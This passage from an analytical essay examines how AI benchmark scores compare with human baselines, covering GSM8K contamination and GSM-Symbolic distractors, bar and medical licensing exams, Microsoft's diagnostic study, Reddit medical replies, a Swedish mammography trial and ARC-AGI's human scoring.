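Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k, but there were exceptions. The Llemma models' public training data include a few of the GSM8K test questions, and the models assigned the test high probability, yet their scores barely dropped. A version of Mistral had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the test especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K scores can also rise because developers train on very similar material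 or release whichever version of a model does best on the test.

A model may be able to answer a question it has seen without remembering it. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns the method even if the answers were in its training data.

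### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

Later in 2024, some of the Apple researchers who went on to write *The Illusion of Thinking* altered the old problems instead of writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They gave these 5,000 questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt. In terms of James's letters, changing these details tests whether a model can recall the method.

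They also wrote questions that each included a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The models o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models.

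| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered it far more, and accuracy mostly did not recover when the models were shown worked solutions to the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models could not reason logically and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

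The small drops in the middle column are weak evidence for this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant when the researchers reworded the worked examples or asked for a short program instead of a written solution.

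The altered questions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numerals in each question. For James's problem, with its 3 pages and 2 friends, the sum is about 0.8. With 30 pages and 20 friends it would be about 2.8, though the problem is solved the same way. Accounting for the larger numbers removed half of the remaining significant effects, so some of the apparent failures of reasoning were due to harder arithmetic.

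A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and most models did score higher on the original questions. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so any unusually easy ones would have raised all the scores together. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under a test that other researchers prefer, though they doubt that such tests add much to their argument. The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, which Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine.

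### Would people ignore the small kiwis?

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild who truly understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they did not test any schoolchildren. Nobody appears to have given people the irrelevant-remark questions since then either, and Apple did not release those questions. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends giving people the GSM-Symbolic problems that models fail, to find out whether the failures come from the model or the wording.

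The nearest human evidence comes from schoolchildren solving similar problems. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 444 Dutch pupils, aged roughly 8 to 12, word problems with and without a useless number. For example, 684 contestants *from 10 different countries* enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupil works out how many finish. On one-step problems, accuracy was 48.8 percent without the extra number and 45.0 percent with it. On two-step problems, it was 35.6 percent without and 32.2 percent with. Neither difference was statistically significant.

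The irrelevant details in the two tests were not equally tempting, so GPT-4o's larger fall of 32 points doesn't show that the children were more robust. Few people would be tempted to subtract ten countries from a number of cyclists, but subtracting the small kiwis is an easier mistake to make. Other studies found larger effects on people. *Word problems*, a review of research on why such problems are difficult, reports that extra information made students less accurate because they believed they should use every number. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), an earlier test of the same weakness in models, cites psychological studies in which irrelevant information misled some children and even adults.

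Acting on an irrelevant remark can also be reasonable. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might suppose that Oliver does not count the small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus wrote 945 usable questions with a distracting remark, and the models' scores fell much as in the Apple study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and only 117 of the questions passed. On those, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

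This result cannot be due only to better models, because GPT-4o was also in the original study. It suggests that many of the supposed failures came from ambiguous questions. However, the check may have been too generous, because remarks that GPT-5.5 easily recognized as irrelevant may also have been easy for other models to ignore. The filter could therefore have removed difficult questions along with unfair ones. A second model that did the same check kept 36 percent of the questions instead of 12 percent, but the fall was still indistinguishable from zero.

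At least one of Apple's examples is hardly ambiguous. Liam is buying school supplies, and the question is what he should pay *now*. Prices were 10 percent lower last year, which doesn't affect the answer of $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90. A careful reader would not do that, although nobody has measured how many hurried readers would.

Newer models still lose some accuracy to distractions. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4 to 93.9 percent on GSM8K as the researchers added more distracting sentences, while a small Qwen model fell from 82.1 to 48.3 percent. Sentences with numbers reduced accuracy more than those without.

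Teachers have long known a human version of this mistake. In a 1980 study, children were told that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, then asked how old the captain was. Among first- and second-graders, 78 percent gave a number, such as 36. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on this and other classic trick problems. GPT-5 did best, with 80 percent acceptable answers.

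They conclude that the models do not make sense of word problems, because a model produces likely text and never builds a picture of the situation. They are more charitable to children, who might know that the captain's age makes no sense but follow the classroom rule that every problem has a numerical answer. The models had reason to follow the same rule. Their prompt presented the task as solving a mathematical word problem, and most problems in the popular collections need only straightforward arithmetic. Excusing only the children would require evidence that the models cannot notice the absurdity, but GPT-4.1 did notice it when it remarked of a character with minus three peaches that this was "unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

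### Revising from past papers

Working through past papers is a legitimate way for a student to prepare for an exam. Exam boards often publish them for this purpose, and the student still has to answer new questions. Because people have limited time and memory, learning a method is usually easier for them than memorizing thousands of answers. A good mark is therefore decent evidence that the student has learned the method.

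GSM8K is divided in the same way, into 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Nobody objects when a student revises for an exam, so it would be a double standard to object when a model trains on the training problems. Objecting when it trains on the test problems is consistent, because a student who had seen the exam paper in advance would lose the mark too.

People also rely on remembered methods more than they may realize. Hickendorff describes how experienced pupils learn to divide when they see a word such as "distributed". When told that Brian lives 17 kilometres from school and Sylvia 8, they tend to answer that the two live 9 kilometres apart, without considering that their homes could be on opposite sides of the school. A good deal of successful schoolwork would not count as reasoning under a standard that excludes recalling a method from a cue.

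The comparison with a student fails in two situations even if nobody has leaked the exam. One is when a model has studied so many questions that almost any new one closely resembles something in its training data. The exam then can't distinguish a flexible method from a huge collection of narrow ones. A student could in principle reach that point too, but would need far more than one lifetime.

An exam score can also mislead when somebody uses it to predict performance outside the exam. A person who is good at one skill is often good at related ones, but The Yale Review points out that this is not a safe assumption about a model. A model's score may accurately measure its performance on the exam material and still be less useful than a person's for predicting performance on anything else.

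New exam questions on the same material can distinguish students who studied from those who memorized leaked answers. Strohmaier and colleagues used 20 published problems from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and wrote 20 more with the same mathematics in different settings. The model o3 solved all 40 on each of five attempts. Fifteen-year-olds had averaged 41 percent on the published problems. Recall of published answers cannot explain o3's score on the new problems, although recall of the methods could.

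### Do models need too much training?

Critics also object to how much material models train on. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from about 160,000 recorded human games and then from more than 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 games in his life. People can learn to recognize and draw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, whereas image-recognition programs have trained on millions of labelled photographs.

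Buckner replies that such comparisons undercount human experience. An infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets at least 6,000 views of it from changing angles, because human vision takes in about ten to twelve distinct images per second. Common sense might count all of this as one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and rats have rehearsed routes through a maze that they never took. Counting these replays too, Buckner estimates that the ten minutes provide tens of thousands of training examples. Similarly, an adult who learns a new character from one look has had years of practice with other characters.

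This way of counting has some support, because networks learn more efficiently from successive frames of video, or when they can replay earlier examples. But 6,000 views of one toy are much less varied than photographs of 6,000 toys, and Lee would have had to replay every game about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total. Buckner's argument shows that "one example" is the wrong count for a person, but it doesn't show that people and networks learn from equal numbers of examples.

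It also deliberately leaves aside language, where the gap is easiest to measure. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Llama-3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have encountered only about 100 million words. Even if a token is only three quarters of a word, the model trained on more than 100,000 times as many words. Buckner's correction does little to close this gap, because replaying a sentence in one's sleep does not add new sentences.

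Llama-3's training covered far more subjects than any teenager knows, however, so its 15 trillion tokens do not measure how much text a model needs to learn English grammar. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, offers a closer comparison. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes how competitors train models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words and then test their grammar.

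Models trained on this scale learn some of what children learn. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a model trained only on conversations between children and their caregivers did better than chance on grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded with individual children between 6 and 36 months old. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less than models trained on artificial text on word meaning and knowledge of the world. This roughly fits the idea that children learn grammar partly from the words they hear, but learn about the world largely by looking and touching, which transcripts leave out.

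Children therefore still seem to learn language far more efficiently than models do. This matters to anyone who uses a model to explain how children learn, but it does not show that the finished model lacks the ability, just as somebody who needed 500 driving lessons can drive as well as somebody who needed 20. The amount of training matters for a test of what a model can do mainly because a model that has read more is more likely to have read the test.

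### Two discoveries from 2026

Research problems avoid contamination because nobody can memorize an answer that does not exist yet. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. For any fixed ε above zero, it should stay below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough. To disprove this, one has to find arrangements of more and more points that exceed the limit for some fixed ε.

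In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model could not have recalled the answer unless everybody had overlooked an existing disproof for decades. It could have recalled methods, but mathematicians also spend years learning methods from other people's proofs, and nobody calls their new theorems memorized because they used those methods. The result refutes the claim that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. It is little evidence of how often they succeed, because one solved problem does not show how many others the model failed to solve.

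A discovery in biology was harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic, Claude's developer, announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

But in CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. If Claude had been trained on those conversations, this would be contamination from a private source, which a search of published papers would not reveal.

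Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is correct, neither the model nor the people directing it could have got the finding from the Copenhagen conversations. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they have no access to the training data.

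Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. This separate objection concerns how much credit Claude deserves, and it could be right even if Claude had never encountered the Copenhagen work.

The match alone does not settle the matter, because groups that search similar data can find the same thing independently, as human scientists often do. But a biologist who had read a rival's unpublished results and then announced the same finding would have to show how they reached it. It is fair to ask the same of Anthropic. The evidence would be the instructions that people gave the agents, a record of each step in the search, and enough access to the training data for somebody outside the company to look for the Copenhagen results.

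## Lawyers and doctors: claims that AI outperforms professionals

Researchers who compare people with machines usually have to recruit people to provide a human baseline, and they often do without one. Professional exams already have a baseline because thousands of people take them every year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. Whether that is true depends on which test-takers the model is compared with.

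### One score, four percentiles

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, tested GPT-4 on the whole exam and put its score at 297 (OpenAI reported 298). The pass mark varies by state, from 260 to 273, so GPT-4 would have passed everywhere that uses the exam. It got 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 68 percent for the average test-taker.

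The organization that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the 90th-percentile figure came from a chart of results for February 2019 in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. The median score on the February chart is about 264, compared with about 282 in July, when most new graduates take the exam.

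Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, compared the same score of 298 with four groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

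No chart exists for the last two groups, so Martínez estimated their scores. First-time candidates average about 287.6 points. Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. On this curve, 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 percent score below 298. The share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 beat is therefore

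(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 31 / 69, or about 45 percent

Martínez's abstract gives 48 percent, but the paper's table gives that figure for a score of 300. The 15th percentile for written work is probably too low, because Martínez left out everyone who scored below 135 of the 200 points for writing, and some of them will have passed thanks to good multiple-choice scores.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason justifies comparing GPT-4 with February candidates. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, so it predates the pandemic too.

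The right comparison group depends on the claim. Showing that GPT-4 could pass requires only the pass mark. Comparing it with new law graduates requires first-time candidates, and comparing it with lawyers requires people who passed. It is hard to think of a claim for which February candidates would be the natural choice. Most of them had failed before, so a graduate who beat 90 percent of them would not impress many employers. Even the comparison with successful candidates is imperfect, because they gain little from scoring far above the pass mark and may not have tried to.

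The score is also less certain than the percentiles suggest. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and an attorney, graded the written answers with the help of sample answers from real candidates. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide and first practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. The researchers also gave GPT-4 each essay question one part at a time, slightly reworded. If the written score was nine points too high, GPT-4's writing would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 would still have passed.

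The prompt also affected GPT-4's score. It answered 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 percent when given tailored instructions and worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. Giving it examples seems fair, since most candidates pay for courses that teach them how to take the exam.

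Martínez objects that GPT-4 effectively took a closed-book exam with the book open, because it had absorbed so much text in training. This objection is less convincing, because nobody says the same of a candidate who has learned the law by heart.

### Why an exam may predict skill in people but not in models

Licensing exams are supposed to identify people who can do a job, and there is some evidence that they do. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) cites research that links doctors' licensing scores to how their patients fare. In its simplest form, such a prediction looks like this:

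expected skill at the job = *a* + *b* × exam score

Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from people who took the exam and then did the job. The exam does not directly test most of what the job involves. No multiple-choice question can show whether a lawyer will notice that a client is leaving something out, or will admit to not knowing enough to handle a case. The score can still predict these abilities to some extent, because related skills tend to go together in people. The Yale Review warned that they may not go together in a model. There is therefore no reason to expect the same *a* and *b* for a model.

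*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) distinguishes two ways the prediction can fail. In population mismatch, the model does not belong to the group on whom researchers calibrated the test. In construct mismatch, the human trait behind the score may not describe anything in the model well. In either case the test still produces a score, but researchers have to work out again how to interpret it.

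It is fair to ask a model for this extra evidence, even though a person with the same score gets a licence, because the exam score alone is weak evidence about a person too. The person has usually also completed a four-year degree and law school before taking the exam. If somebody with no legal education answered every question perfectly, few clients would want them in court the next day.

Some other objections to the bar exam are reasons to trust it less for people and models alike, so they do not justify treating models differently. Martínez points out that the exam tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions.

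Researchers can check whether a model's exam scores predict its performance on other tasks. *LegalScope* (2026) compares legal exam scores with performance on tasks drawn from real cases, across 28 groups of models. The correlation was 0.82 for English exams and 0.87 for Chinese ones. For English exams, the correlation between the models' rankings was lower, at 0.64.

This is good evidence that a model's exam score tells us something about its performance outside the exam. It does not show that a model with the same exam score as a lawyer can handle cases as well as that lawyer. The correlation could be just as high if all the models did much worse on cases than lawyers with similar exam scores. Ruling this out would require lawyers' results on both the exams and the cases.

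### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medical exams have the same problem. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, write that AI systems now get nearly perfect scores on the American licensing exam, but its multiple-choice questions reward memorization and make the systems look more competent than they are. Their team at Microsoft built a test closer to what doctors do.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils who has not improved on antibiotics. They can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers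 and test results. If the published case does not mention a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test-taker was on the wrong track.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the diagnoses on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counted as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the right one. o3 was also one of the models being tested, which could have biased the grades. But when doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with only five of o3's grades, and they thought four of those were too strict.

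Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play five doctors who debate a case. One keeps a list of likely diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. The most accurate version runs several of these panels and combines their conclusions.

| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
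| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could take as much time and order as many tests as they wanted, but Microsoft asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes per case. They were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. According to King and Nori, they also had no access to colleagues or textbooks.

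Nori and colleagues explain that the cases are online, so a physician with a search engine could have looked up the answer. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, not an AI tool's, and some search engines now show AI summaries. King and Nori describe the result as "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, reply that the study took away the core resources of modern medicine. They add that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis, and that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual.

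The reason for blocking search engines is sound, but it hardly explains why a doctor could not open a textbook. Formally, both sides worked under the same conditions, since the models were not searching the internet either. But those conditions suit a system that has stored a great deal of medical text better than they suit people trained to look things up and refer patients to specialists. Each physician also worked alone, while MAI-DxO imitates a team. Nori and colleagues themselves say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master all these cases, and ask whether a whole hospital team would be a better comparison.

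Some possible objections do not explain the gap. The imitation of teamwork cannot be the main cause, because o3 did almost as well without it. The small number of physicians makes it hard to generalize to specialists, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses, and the best of them got 41 percent right, fewer than GPT-4o. The models were scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on only the 56 most recent, but the models tended to do better on those 56. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are also an unlikely explanation.

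The study therefore shows that o3 is far better than a generalist without references at diagnosing rare and difficult cases. It does not support King and Nori's broader claim that AI's clinical reasoning abilities exceed "those of any individual physician" in many respects, because no specialist took part. It also does not show how much textbooks or colleagues would have helped, since none of the physicians had them.

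The test also could not measure how often a system would find disease in healthy people, because every patient in it had a serious illness. A doctor who always suspected something rare might do well on this test but would alarm many patients in general practice.

Other research also shows that the result depends on the kind of doctor. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was about as accurate as non-expert doctors and significantly less accurate than experts. The models in those studies are now old, but a headline could truthfully have said either that AI matched doctors or that it fell short of them.

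### Answering patients on Reddit

The doctors in the Microsoft study knew they were being tested. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) instead used replies that doctors had already written on a Reddit forum, where volunteers answer strangers' medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are doctors. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from October 2022 that a physician had answered, and gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

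Three health professionals from a team of five rated each pair of replies without being told who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6 percent of 585 ratings. They rated 78.5 percent of the chatbot's replies good or very good, compared with 22.1 percent of the physicians'. They also rated 45.1 percent of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'.

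The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looked through the data and found that many of the physicians had been curt. One person worried about arm pain when sneezing got the reply "The answer simply is no." Length explains part of the chatbot's advantage, but probably not all of it. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the raters still preferred the chatbot 62 percent of the time.

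The raters did not separately check whether the replies were accurate, though they could consider accuracy when judging quality. Their overall preferences also did not always match their ratings of the medical information. One person had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed the warning signs that would warrant an emergency room visit. All three raters preferred the chatbot's longer reply, although on average they had rated the quality of the physician's information higher.

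The five raters were also co-authors of the study, which matters more if they could guess who had written each answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of advice about medicines, evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 judgments. The physicians did better in that study, although their answers were again much shorter (a median of 77 words, against 186 for the chatbot), so longer answers do not always do better.

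Researchers can remove the difference in length between human and chatbot answers. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten exchanges from real medical records and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. This makes the content easier to compare, but it also removes a real advantage of the chatbot, which can write 200 words in seconds while a busy doctor cannot.

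Later work suggests that the preference was not limited to the five raters. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies as better and more empathic. But participants found a reply more empathic if they believed a physician had written it, regardless of who actually had. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician. Rating the same words lower because a machine wrote them is a double standard if the question is how kind the words are, but it is easier to defend if empathy means that somebody cares.

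Newer models have done well against the same kind of baseline. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, compares Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with Reddit replies from users labelled as physicians. The physicians' replies got significantly more negative ratings than the models' replies on nine of the ten qualities assessed, and about as many on the tenth, use of references.

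Whether unpaid volunteers are a fair baseline depends on what the chatbot would replace. They are the right baseline for someone who would otherwise post on Reddit, but a poor guide to how doctors answer their own patients, whose history they know and for whom they are responsible. Collins points out, in AI's favour, that people who discuss whether it should replace doctors often picture a skilled physician with an excellent bedside manner rather than the range of doctors who exist. This is an example of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation, and the remedy is to measure the care patients actually get.

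### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that tested AI in the care of real patients. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to Sweden's standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

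The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, but with only about 80 or 90 such cancers in each group, the true value could plausibly be between 0.65 and 1.18. The trial was designed to find out whether AI support was at most 20 percent worse. It met that standard, because 1.18 is below 1.20, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

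Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI support, at 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent. Both groups had the same specificity, meaning that 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.0 without. These rates show where the sensitivity figures come from:

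sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

- with AI support: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent
- without: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74 percent

Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent. Randomization should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers to begin with, so some of the extra tumours might have caused symptoms only years later, and others might never have done any harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is probably real, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide stronger evidence.

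The design avoids several problems of the other comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned women to get AI support or not, so differences in the women's health are unlikely to explain the result. The radiologists in the comparison group worked as they normally do. Because most of the women were healthy, the researchers could count false alarms, which was impossible with Microsoft's cases. The outcome was cancer, whereas Ayers and colleagues had only the opinions of people reading two replies.

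The trial, however, tested a way of organizing screening. It cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, and its results so far concern cancers, not deaths. It also does not show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

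## Puzzle benchmarks that people are said to solve completely

Professional exams come with thousands of human scores, but designers of puzzle benchmarks have to collect their own, and some report that humans can solve every item. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how well people and machines work out unfamiliar rules. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the test.

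A task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Two people tried the private tasks of the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they scored 97 and 98 percent individually and solved every task between them. So even in the first version, the 100 percent was a joint score. Individual scores are much further from 100 in the two later versions.

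### Who took the tests, and what counted as solving them

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the second version on 407 members of the public from a wide range of occupations. Participants worked alone for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Between two and ten people tried each task. A task passed to further checks if at least two of them solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts (about two thirds of the tasks had only one test grid). After those checks, at least two people had solved each task in the final test.

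Individually, people solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted, or 75 percent averaged task by task. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize said that the average person scored 66 percent, but that the combined answers of five to ten people would include every correct one. The 66 percent may slightly understate people's ability, because a task counted as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds before moving on.

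The third version replaces the grids with short turn-based video games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes testing 486 people in San Francisco, who received similar pay. About ten people played each game, and each had a single attempt of at most 30 minutes. A game was eligible for the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level.

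ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Official scores come from private games, which the foundation made harder for people and machines alike, so people probably finished fewer of those.

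### How a panel reaches 100 percent

Suppose that ten people each have a 60 percent chance of solving a puzzle, and that one person's success tells us nothing about another's. The puzzle passes if at least two of them solve it. It fails if nobody does, or if exactly one person does:

P(at least two solve it) = 1 − 0.4¹⁰ − (10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹) = 99.8 percent

In a set of 500 such puzzles, about 499 would pass, although panel members solve only 60 percent of them on average. Even a puzzle that four out of five people fail to solve has a 62 percent chance of passing.

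The designers then revise or discard the puzzles that fail, which brings the figure to exactly 100 percent. Because a puzzle must pass to be included, the figure would have been 100 percent however good or bad the participants were. Their ability instead affects how many puzzles the designers have to discard.

A panel is the right reference for showing that a puzzle can be solved. If at least two strangers solve it without help, it has a solution, the instructions are adequate and no special training is necessary. With a check like this, the Apple team would have avoided using impossible river-crossing puzzles. A panel may also be the right comparison for a machine that would replace a team, as Nori and colleagues suggested for hospital diagnosis.

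The panel's pooled score is the wrong reference for a claim about what a person can do. "People score 100 percent and the model scores 3" suggests that somebody solves everything, and ARC-AGI-2 provides no evidence that such a person exists. The panel could not achieve this score even as a group, because if ten people give four different answers, somebody has to pick the right one without the answer key, which is used to calculate the pooled score. The equivalent for machines would be to let ten models answer and give credit if any two were right.

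In May 2025 the best model in Chollet and colleagues' comparison scored 3 percent, far below even the average participant's 66 percent. The choice of human reference mattered more by December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and that the best had reached 91.25 percent. Those systems scored well above the average participant but below the 100 percent attributed to "humans".

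### A different 100 percent for models

In ARC-AGI-3, the scores of people and models don't even measure the same thing. The 100 percent for people means that at least two players finished each game. A model's score depends on how many moves it needed. The official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, gives each completed level

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of moves the model took and *h* is the number taken by the median player among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as this player gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more (the sixth has six times the weight of the first), and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

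The two measures can rank players in opposite orders. In a game with six levels whose weights add up to 21, a player who finishes the first five in the median number of moves and then gets stuck scores 15/21, or 71 percent, without solving the game. Another player who solves the game by finishing all six levels, but takes twice the median number of moves, scores only 25 percent.

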